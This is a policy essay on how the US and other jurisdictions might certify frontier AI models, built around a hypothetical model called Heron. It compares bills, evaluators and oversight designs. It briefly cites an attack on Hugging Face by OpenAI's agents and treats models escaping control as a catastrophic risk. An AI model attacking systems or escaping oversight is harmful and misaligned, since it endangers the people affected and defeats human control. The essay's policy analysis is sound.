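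Between June and July, the sponsors shortened the deadline for developers to report incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and added a public register of large developers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. A less noticed change concerns who would license private evaluators. The June draft gave that power to the Commerce Department's testing centre, now CAISSI, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would also have established the centre in law and given it $300 million over three years, about ten times its present budget. The July bill gives the licensing power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. In the basic model, this ties the regulator's bias more closely to the president's.

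### What the FRONTIER Act settles and what it leaves open

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

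Those definitions set how large a harm must be, but not how likely. The private evaluators, called IVOs in both the bill and California's law, would assess whether a developer achieves "acceptable" mitigation. The bill defines mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The definition does not specify how to weigh a life against a gain in productivity, or whether a small chance of an enormous disaster should count for more than its expected harm.

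Suppose Heron has $2 billion in expected benefits and carries a 1% chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, or $1.3 billion at $13 million a life, which is close to the figure the Transportation Department uses. Heron passes because its benefits exceed that loss. An evaluator who gave extra weight to mass death would fail it on the same test results. The bill would have federal officials set minimum requirements for assessments. Those officials could narrow this disagreement, but Congress would have left to them one of the most political questions in the statute.

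Coverage depends on money as well as computing power. Only a developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months would have to retain an IVO, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. If Heron's developer had spent $12 billion on AI but had $4 billion in revenue, it would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly compliance audit but would not need an IVO, however dangerous Heron was.

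The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for coverage by regulation, but not lower them. This protects small companies from a regulator who wants to expand the law's reach. But if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law. Developers' methods have been improving quickly, so legislators might regret keeping this technical judgement for themselves.

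The bill also does not require anyone to approve Heron before release. An IVO would assess the developer continuously, and would have 72 hours to refer a model that it judged an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model, but would have to make a written finding for a final order, state what would end the restriction, and send each order to Congress. Orders would expire unless the Secretary renewed them on a new finding, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary bore the burden of proof. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast had this kind of procedure in mind. *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House* (Whitford, 2026) quotes Trahan's description of current federal oversight as "ad hoc, opaque and blunt", and the section on suspensions addresses that criticism most directly. The section would also be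 the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department based its June order against Fable 5 on export-control law and national security, so a court might have to decide whether the new section would prevent a similar order.

### How the rival drafts divide the work

The Gottheimer–Lawler bill comes closest to certification before release. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the regulations with the Defense Department and the NSA, and the NSA would look for capabilities that enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. His bill gives the NSA the most discretion of the four. Through its recommendations to developers, the NSA would in practice decide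 how much risk to tolerate as well as how to measure it.

Anthropic's draft keeps more in the statute. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays Politico's account of the draft. The draft's numerical thresholds match the FRONTIER Act's, but its list of causes is narrower. Private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The department would have to go to a federal judge to halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. A judge with life tenure is hard for a president to influence, but would need to understand the test results quickly. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

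Senators were still negotiating their version in September, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on the talks. The Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block unsafe models, and companies could challenge it in court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. A duty of care is a broad standard, so unless the final text defined it closely, judges would decide much of what it required.

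| Proposal | Harm it addresses | Who examines models or developers | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Licensed private evaluators, for the largest developers | Commerce Secretary |
| Gottheimer–Lawler | Serious cyber threats and weapons of mass destruction | NSA | NSA, through its recommendations |
| Senate draft | Catastrophic risks | In dispute in September | Government, subject to challenge in court |
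| Anthropic's draft | The FRONTIER Act's numbers, from three listed causes | Registered private evaluators | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

All four focus on catastrophic risks, which is encouraging for keeping certification out of partisan conflict. Their sponsors disagree mainly about whom to trust with the decision.

### Why the FRONTIER Act may lose its Republican co-author

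Obernolte was still working for the bill in mid-September. Saxena reports that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Democrats then won the House, and on 19 November Trahan released an outline of her reworked bill. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. He was the original bill's lead sponsor and had not withdrawn his support for it, so the partnership was in doubt but not over. The original will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and the real test of the partnership will be who sponsors the next version.

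Preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws, is the most likely cause of the split. The July bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas of frontier safety it covers. Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Companies want preemption because it would give them one set of rules. Without it, a Republican who has accepted audits and million-dollar penalties has much less to offer companies in return.

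Obernolte's position within his party adds to the difficulty. The L.A. Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) describes him as close to Trump's base but having had to work around its dislike of interfering with business. Trahan's revision also adds disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build other AI systems, which Obernolte may object to. Neither Lau and colleagues nor Broadband Breakfast reports a reason from Obernolte himself.

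Trahan had been under pressure from the other side since June. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter AI rules, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state legislation, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that it did more harm than good because of its preemption clause. The sponsors narrowed the clause in July and won over some critics. After the election, Trahan had less need to compromise with House Republicans.

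Some legislators' positions on federal preemption cross party lines. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposes broad preemption. He wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks and states to handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. In September, Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena's readers that Congress needed to "get Jay's legislation done".

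If a federal statute overrides only weaker state laws, legislators must also delegate the decision about which state laws are weaker. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would make that decision. Suppose the federal law gave developers 72 hours to report incidents, while a state gave them 15 days but applied its rule to many more companies. An agency, a court and a state attorney general could each give a different answer about which law is more protective, so legislators would have to specify in the statute which of them decides.

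Preemption has little to do with whether Heron is safe, yet it could turn the leading safety bill into one party's bill. Congress could create the certifier in one statute and decide whether to preempt state laws in another. But Republicans may not vote for the certifier without preemption. Democrats would need a few Republican votes to get a bill through the Senate, and many more to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber.

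### Keeping the certificate narrow

Legislators also have to decide what a certificate covers, and a broad one could bring in disputes unrelated to catastrophe, most clearly over ideological neutrality. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* lists among several deregulatory AI orders that preceded the June 2026 order. The 2025 order requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and treats diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideology that developers should not build into them. It covers only government purchases, so private customers can still buy models that don't meet its requirements.

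If Congress made neutrality a condition of Heron's certificate, a refusal to certify it could mean either that Heron could explain how to make a pathogen or that officials disliked its answers about race. A Democratic administration might keep the neutrality label but test for discrimination instead. Each change would give the other party a reason to distrust the whole certificate, including the findings on weapons.

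As a rough illustration from the basic model, suppose legislators are equally ignorant about safety and neutrality, so that deciding both themselves gives a loss of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. If they delegate safety to an agency with a bias of 0.3, the loss on safety falls to 0.3² = 0.09. But if the agency's bias on neutrality exceeds about 0.64, delegating both gives a loss above 0.50, and legislators should refuse the package even though they would gain by delegating safety alone. Something similar happened in Illinois, where Republican support fell when the state's AI bills moved from video interviews to reporting applicants' race.

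There is still a serious case for a broader certificate. People are more likely to encounter a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself than one that helps to build a weapon, and they may find it absurd that a government would certify the first as safe. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call that state laws already did far more than the June draft on child safety and consumer protection. Neutrality can also be partly measured. Developers have published tests that give a model mirrored requests from the left and the right and compare its answers. And a model that covertly influenced millions of voters could do grave damage without injuring anyone.

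Some social harms don't divide the parties. In the experiment by Toscano and Stone, both Trump and Harris voters favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Heron's certificate should still leave out such harm, mainly because it calls for different evidence. Evaluators can test for weapons knowledge in a laboratory before release, but harm to teenagers depends on how an app presents the model, how long they use it and who supervises them. A separate law can deal with that. The FRONTIER Act would leave in place state laws that protect minors, as well as rules for the businesses that use AI. The certificate should have a narrow name to match its scope, such as "catastrophic-risk certificate", so that nobody takes it for a promise that the product is good for children.

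### Voting on a whole list of base closures

Congress once delegated the politically painful decision of which military bases to close. By the 1980s the United States had more bases than it needed, and most members of Congress wanted fewer. But every base had a representative and two senators who wanted to keep it, and Congress had made closures so hard that the Pentagon completed almost none for a decade.

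Laws of 1988 and 1990 changed the procedure for closing military bases. Under the 1990 law, the Defense Secretary published criteria and proposed a list of closures, and an independent commission held hearings and could change the list. The president then had to accept or reject the whole list, though he could send it back once. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a joint resolution against the entire list within 45 days. Members could speak up for a local base and vote against the list without stopping the closures. In 2005 the House rejected a resolution of disapproval by 324 votes to 85. The political scientist Kenneth Mayer argued in 1995 that delegation had worked because it solved a collective problem that members recognised but could not solve by voting on bases one at a time.

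Five rounds between 1988 and 2005 closed more than 100 major bases, but political support did not last. In 1995 President Clinton accepted the commission's list but arranged for private contractors to keep jobs at two large air force depots in California and Texas, two states with many electoral votes. Republicans accused him of interfering to help his re-election, and Congress did not authorise another round until 2001. That round, held in 2005, disappointed even its supporters. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that one-time costs had risen from an estimated $21 billion to about $35 billion, while expected savings over 20 years had fallen by 72%. During the 2010s the Pentagon repeatedly asked for another round, and Congress refused.

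Clinton's intervention damaged the process by making the result look partisan, and the cost overruns damaged it by making the experts look unreliable. A certifier could suffer the first kind of damage if a president found a way around its refusal of one company's model, and the second if a model it had approved caused a disaster.

The all-or-nothing vote could work for the safety standard but would not suit individual AI models. A list of base closures spreads the losses over many districts, whereas a vote on Heron would concern one company and invite the fight that delegation is meant to avoid. For the standard, the certifier could propose a table of tolerated risks every two years, with an escape rate and a confidence level for each test. The table would take effect unless Congress rejected all of it by joint resolution, which the president could veto. A member who wanted to reject the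 limit on cyberattacks would therefore have to reject the limit on biological weapons too.

### What judges will decide after Loper Bright

The wording of the statute has mattered more since June 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

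Congress can still delegate, but it has to do so expressly. The Court accepted that a statute may authorise an agency to define a term or fill in details, and that a judge should then check only whether the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. Judges also still defer to agencies on facts. If the statute sets an escape limit and the certifier finds that Heron exceeds it, a court will probably not repeat the tests.

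The FRONTIER Act only partly passes this test. It requires the Under Secretary to write criteria for when a change to a model is substantial, so officials could update the meaning as developers found new ways to modify their systems. Rep. Lori Trahan's office does not list a rulemaking on the meaning of "imminent", which the bill defines only as "present or impending". If the Secretary suspended Heron because it might help with an attack within a year, a federal judge in Washington would decide whether a year counted as imminent. Congress could avoid this by setting a number of months or by explicitly letting the certifier choose one. Otherwise, a court might first settle the question in a case about a famous company that both political parties are following.

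### The democratic objection

The most basic complaint about delegation is that unelected officials end up making the law. Theodore Lowi argued in *The End of Liberalism* (1969) that when legislators hand over power without clear standards, organised interests bargain with agencies over what the law will be. David Schoenbrod added in *Power Without Responsibility* (1993) that legislators like the arrangement because they can claim credit for a popular goal and blame the agency for the burdens of meeting it. A member of Congress could vote for the FRONTIER Act, tell voters that he had made AI safe, and a year later attack the Commerce Department for suspending Heron.

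This has had little success as a legal argument. The Supreme Court requires only that Congress give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and 1935 is the only year in which it struck down statutes for lacking one. It applied the same test in 2025, when it upheld a subsidy scheme for telephone and internet service. A statute could satisfy that test and still leave voters with no one to hold responsible.

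In a 1985 article, the administrative law scholar Jerry Mashaw replied that delegation can make government more responsive, because voters choose a president knowing that he will run the agencies, and policy can change after an election without waiting for Congress. This argument is a good defence of the Food and Drug Administration's parent department or of the June 2026 order, but it does not fit an insulated AI certifier, whose purpose is to stop individual verdicts from changing with the president. Supporters of insulation therefore cannot rely on both Mashaw's reply and Majone's.

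In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), the political philosopher Philip Pettit offered a reply that fits insulation better. He argues that some decisions serve the public badly when elected politicians make them, because the politicians have a private stake in the result. The standard example is drawing the boundaries of their own constituencies. A president who wants an American company to win a race, or who is quarrelling with one, has a similar stake in whether Heron passes. Voters can reasonably want someone else to make that decision.

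Pettit's reply covers the verdict on a model but not the amount of risk the country accepts, because legislators have no special conflict of interest in setting that amount and voters have good reason to want a say in it. The objection is therefore strong against the FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable risk and against the discretion that Gottheimer and Lawler would give the NSA. It would be weaker against a statute that stated the tolerated risks or made Congress vote on a table of them. Members could still blame the certifier for misjudging Heron, but they would have to defend the limit it had applied.

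## Choosing the certifier: public agency, private evaluator or the developer itself

Even if Congress sets the limits, somebody still has to test Heron against them and sign the result. A public agency could do it, as the FDA does for medicines. So could a private evaluator with a government licence, or the developer's own engineers under supervision. California has chosen private evaluators, Europe leaves most of the testing to developers, and the Gottheimer–Lawler bill would use the NSA. The choice affects how much the tests reveal and whom people will suspect if they dislike the result.

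| Certifier | Expertise | Access to secrets | Exposure to party pressure | Exposure to industry pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public agency | Limited by pay and budget | Classified information, plus whatever the law makes developers disclose | High unless the law insulates it | Moderate, through access and future jobs |
| Private evaluator that the developer hires | Good but scarce | What the developer agrees to show | Lower, though officials control its licence | High |
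| Private evaluator that an agency assigns and pays from a common fund | Good but scarce | What the law makes developers disclose | Moderate, because officials control the fund too | Lower |
| Developer's own staff | Best | All of the company's own, but little classified information | Low, unless the company itself becomes a party issue | Very high |

### Expertise, secrets and pressure

The engineers who built Heron know it best. They can look at its training data and rerun a test a thousand times. But they also own shares in the company and work for managers who have promised investors a launch date, so they are under pressure to certify Heron. Supervision can reduce that pressure only if the supervisors know enough to notice what the engineers have left out.

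Outsiders start with less knowledge and have to pay for computing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 worth of API credits (prepaid use of a model) to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. CAISSI's annual budget of $10 million would cover the credits for 25 such investigations, with nothing left for salaries. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that OpenAI supplied METR's credits free. METR may have been candid about OpenAI, but it could not easily repeat the work if the company stopped giving it credits. Its investigators also used a model from the same family as the attacking agents, and that model might have the same blind spots.

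A public agency can more easily use classified information, but it has more trouble hiring. Most federal salaries stop at about $200,000 a year, and AI companies pay good researchers several times that. An agency is also the easiest certifier for a president to control.

Private certifiers are harder for politicians to control than public agencies, but they can still come under political pressure. The American Bar Association (ABA), a private association of lawyers, accredits US law schools under recognition from the federal Education Department. One of its standards required schools to show a commitment to diversity. In April 2025 Trump told the department to consider withdrawing the ABA's recognition over that standard, which the ABA had already suspended. An AI evaluator that tested only for catastrophic risks would give politicians less to attack. It could still become a target if its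 founders or donors had taken a side in the election fights over AI.

### What California enacted

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, leaves testing to private evaluators and has a state agency decide which of them qualify. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency designates these evaluators, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). It must write and publish the application rules and criteria by 1 January 2028, but it has no deadline for designating the first IVO. The agency is part of the governor's administration, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will oversee most of this work.

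The agency has to consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI models, employs people with enough technical skill, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An independent applicant doesn't depend on those companies for its operations or management, and it reaches its conclusions free of their control. A developer may pay an IVO at reasonable market rates, but whether or how much it pays may not depend on the result. This rules out the most obvious form of bias, but Heron's developer can still pick its evaluator and switch to a different one next year.

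SB 813's scheme is voluntary, and it will produce a list of qualified evaluators but no certificate for Heron. Heron's developer could release the model in California without consulting an IVO, and a favourable report would not be a state endorsement. If someone sued the developer over harm caused by Heron, an audit to one of the agency's standards would be relevant evidence but would not settle the case. An IVO also doesn't have to publish its findings about Heron. Its annual report covers its methods, any changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence, and updates to its application, and the IVO may redact trade secrets and security information from the report.

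According to CIO Dive, Newsom signed AB 1405 the same day, creating a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Anthropic wrote in its letter supporting SB 813 that auditors check the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, while IVOs have the expertise to test the models themselves.

Legislators had a practical reason to start with lists of qualified people. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes several earlier California bills that would have required independent AI audits. None had become law with the requirement intact. SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI law, lost its audit clause before it passed. Business groups opposing AB 1405 had called the AI auditing trade "virtually non-existent". Requiring audits before there were auditors would lead to either delays or bad audits.

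### How SB 813 lost most of its opponents

The version of SB 813 that senators considered in April 2025 was much stronger. The state's attorney general would have designated private regulators to certify individual models. If a certified model injured someone, the certificate would have been a defence in court. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee, whose analysis appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), objected that this came close to total immunity for anyone who had not caused the harm intentionally. They gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the software's developer. The staff also warned that private regulators competing for clients would lower their standards.

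Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's Democratic author, agreed to replace the defence with a weaker presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. That presumption was also gone by the time the Senate passed the bill on 27 January 2026. In that version, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), a new state commission would designate IVOs, which could then certify models and withdraw certificates.

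By June the commission had seven seats, and the governor would have filled five of them. Encode, an AI safety group, wanted the legislature to have a share, and McNerney agreed to let each chamber appoint one member. But by 24 August legislators had dropped the commission and given its work to the Government Operations Agency. Assembly staff had estimated that the commission version would probably cost tens of millions of dollars, so dropping it saved money, but it also removed the provision for the governor and legislature to share control. The 24 August text still barred IVOs from any financial dependence on the companies they assessed, but two days later legislators replaced that ban with the rule allowing payment at market rates.

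On 30 August the Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 37 to 0. The Senate's two votes are a fairer measure of how Republican support changed, because they come from the same chamber. *CA Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the 31–7 vote in January bipartisan, but only one Republican voted for the bill, with seven against and two not voting. In August at least seven of the ten Republican senators must have voted yes, because Democrats held only 30 seats. Assembly Republicans remained divided, with eight in favour, six against and five not voting.

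Narrowing the bill probably explains much of the change. In January nine organisations were on record against it. They included consumer lawyers and child-protection advocates, who objected to the liability shield, as well as business groups. By 30 August only the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, was still officially listed as an opponent. Two Assembly Republicans, Josh Hoover and Joe Patterson, did not vote in committee in July, when the bill still included the commission, but voted for the final version.

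The bill was narrowed between the two Senate votes, but in that time OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic came out in support of the bill. The roll calls don't record senators' reasons, so the effect of narrowing the bill can't be separated from that of the summer's news. Either way, the 37–0 vote was for a law that imposes no obligations on developers who want to ignore it, so it is weak evidence that the parties would agree on a certifier with the power to hold back Heron.

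### Compulsory audits in Illinois and supervision in Europe

Illinois legislators went further in May 2026 by passing SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker indicated he would sign. The bill applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. The auditor gets access to all material reasonably necessary for the job and must report any conflicts of interest and serious departures from the law's requirements. The state's attorney general can read the full report, while the public gets a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

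The weakness is that the auditor checks the developer against a plan the developer wrote. If Heron's plan promised 100 escape tests, the auditor could confirm that the company had run all 100 but would not have to decide whether 100 were enough.

The European Union gives a public body more power but leaves most of the testing to developers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 supplies the details. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model and to use independent evaluators. They may skip the independent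 evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Most big American developers signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

EU regulators do not have to approve a model before its release, but since August 2026 the AI Office has had the power under the Act to demand information, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This requires fewer public evaluators than certification before release, but the AI Office may discover a problem only after millions of people are using the model. An American certifier could learn from European test results, but making Heron's certificate depend on them would draw the certificate into the parties' disagreement over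 international coordination.

### The case for licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the best-known argument for private certifiers in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They think governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies regulating themselves are not accountable to voters. Under their scheme, a government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that can show they achieve these outcomes. Each developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one, so the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving the same outcomes.

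This division of work could help keep party politics out of approvals. Elected officials would make the value judgement about acceptable risk, and a private firm would apply it to Heron. With several firms in the market, a president could not change every verdict by replacing one official. Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, predicted a "race to the top" as developers sought approval from respected evaluators.

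Experience in other markets better supports the Judiciary Committee staff, who expected the opposite. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues studied about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where drivers choose the garage that tests their car. Garages with more competitors nearby were more likely to pass a car. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Falling house prices caused many of those downgrades, but the agencies also had a reason to be generous, because the banks could take their business elsewhere.

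Hadfield and Clark expect the government to catch lenient regulators by their results and take away their licences. That could work for common failures, such as chatbots giving wrong medical advice. It would work badly for catastrophes, because even a careless regulator may go years without one. Suppose a lenient regulator oversees five models, each with a 2% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and a strict one oversees five models with a 0.5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chances of a clean record after five years are

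0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60 for the lenient regulator and 0.995²⁵ ≈ 0.88 for the strict one.

Most likely, neither regulator has had a disaster, and the government cannot tell them apart without checking their work directly.

How the government pays regulators matters too. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han used a game-theory model to compare payment schemes. In the model, a bounty for catching unsafe developers worked poorly because developers could adjust their behaviour to the regulators' level of effort, leaving little to catch. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators steadily and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found. The government would still need its own way of discovering what regulators missed.

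### Who pays the auditor

A two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a different way of assigning, paying and checking private auditors. Industrial plants there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to place 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random, under new rules. These plants were randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent engineers repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

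Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. They had reported many readings just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a non-compliant reading as compliant. The difference remained when the researchers compared each auditor's reports under both sets of rules, so it did not come from assigning more honest auditors to work under the new rules. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the worst polluters making most of the reduction.

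The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool or the repeat measurements. A government that copied only the pool might see a smaller improvement.

For Heron, under the whole package, developers would pay fees into a fund, an agency would draw an evaluator by lot from the qualified IVOs, and a second team would repeat a sample of the tests. If the evaluator had softened ten results and each test had a one in five chance of being repeated, the chance that the second team would retest at least one softened result would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. SB 813 requires none of this. Anthropic's policy proposal of June 2026 suggests government money or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer.

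AI would be a harder case than air pollution. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings, but two competent teams can get different results from the same model because they prompted it differently. Gujarat also had plenty of auditors to assign. If only three firms can test a frontier model and one already advises its developer, only two are left for the lottery, so the fund might first have to pay to train more evaluators.

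### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that AI regulation should follow the example of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. The FAA is an appealing model because flying is very safe and few voters have partisan opinions about aircraft certification. But its certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows that a certifier can fail badly without any partisan conflict.

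The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work, because it cannot afford enough engineers to check every component and the manufacturers know their aircraft better. From 2009 Boeing chose the employees who did this work, and they reported to Boeing managers. By the time of the 737 MAX, an FAA office of roughly 40 people oversaw about 1,500 people in Boeing's certification unit. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

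The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that relied on a single sensor and could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful and let it operate at lower speeds. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but the Transportation Department's inspector general found that key certification engineers did not. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

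Republicans and Democrats had not fought over any of this. In October 2018 the Senate voted 93–6 for an aviation law that, among many other things, made it harder for the FAA to take back work it had delegated to manufacturers. Trump signed it 24 days before the Lion Air crash. Both parties also backed the December 2020 reform, which gave the FAA a say in which of the manufacturers' employees may do safety-critical certification work and set penalties for managers who interfere with them. The earlier consensus may even have done harm, because neither party had much reason to look closely at an arrangement both supported.

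If Heron's developer certified its own model, the danger would be greater than it was with Boeing. Boeing's engineers worked to detailed standards that the FAA had built up over decades, and a crash leaves wreckage for investigators to examine. AI evaluators work to much newer standards. The 737 MAX also shows how a certifier loses credibility abroad. Regulators in China and Europe had usually followed the FAA's lead, but they grounded the aircraft before it did.

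### What private bodies may lawfully decide

The Constitution also limits how much power a private certifier could have. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set hours and wages for the whole industry. Four years later it upheld a new law under which producers could propose coal prices but a government commission made the final decision. Private bodies can therefore help regulate as long as a public body stays in charge.

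The Court applied that rule in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about subsidies for telephone and internet service. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses a private non-profit company to estimate what the subsidies will cost, and those estimates help determine how much telecoms companies must pay. Opponents argued that the company was in effect setting a tax, partly because the proposed charge takes effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three because the company has to follow the FCC's rules and cannot make policy, and the FCC can revise its figures.

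The timing of government review can matter as well. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices stockbrokers, probably could not expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had a chance to review the decision.

SB 813 largely avoids the problem because nobody has to follow an IVO's recommendations. The FRONTIER Act would also be fairly safe, since its IVOs could only refer a dangerous model to the Commerce Secretary. A federal law that barred Heron's release without an IVO's certificate would be easier to challenge, because a private firm's refusal would keep the model off the market before any official had looked at it. Congress could instead have the IVO recommend a verdict, give a public agency a fixed time to accept or reject it, and let the developer ask for a fresh review.

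After the 2025 decision, a court might accept an agency that let nearly every recommendation take effect unread. But that would repeat the FAA's mistake with Boeing, so the agency would need enough engineers of its own to disagree with the evaluator. Requiring an official's signature also brings back some of the partisan pressure that private evaluators were supposed to reduce, especially if the president can fire that official.

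## Protecting the certifier's members, staff and budget

The official who signs Heron's certificate may have to refuse a company that the president favours, or approve one that he is fighting. Her decision may depend on whether he can fire her for it. For most of a century Congress guarded against this by giving sensitive decisions to commissions whose members the president could remove only for misconduct or neglect. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down that protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for reasons that apply to most other federal commissions. A new AI certifier would have to rely on weaker protections, several of which recently failed at the government's vaccine committee.

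### What each protection prevents

Suppose Congress created a five-member commission to certify models like Heron. Fixed, staggered terms would keep a new president from replacing everyone at once. If members served ten years and one term ended every two years, a president would normally fill two seats in his first four years and would need re-election to appoint a majority. With five-year terms, one ending each year, he would have a majority in the third year. Resignations would let him reach a majority sooner. Long terms also make the commission less accountable to voters, because it continues to reflect the choices of presidents they have since replaced.

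A party-balance rule, such as a limit of three members from one party, keeps members on the body who have a reason to object publicly if the majority distorts a verdict. The rule fits awkwardly with the body's aim of keeping party out of its work, because reporters can describe every vote by party, and voters would learn from a 3–2 split on Heron which side to take. A president can also get around the rule by choosing an opposition member who agrees with him or by leaving the seat empty.

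For-cause removal protection stops a president from dismissing a member over a certification decision. It matters even if the president never tries to, because a member who could be dismissed at any time may guess what the president wants and decide accordingly. The protection doesn't remove the pressure on a member who hopes to be reappointed, so it works best with long, nonrenewable terms.

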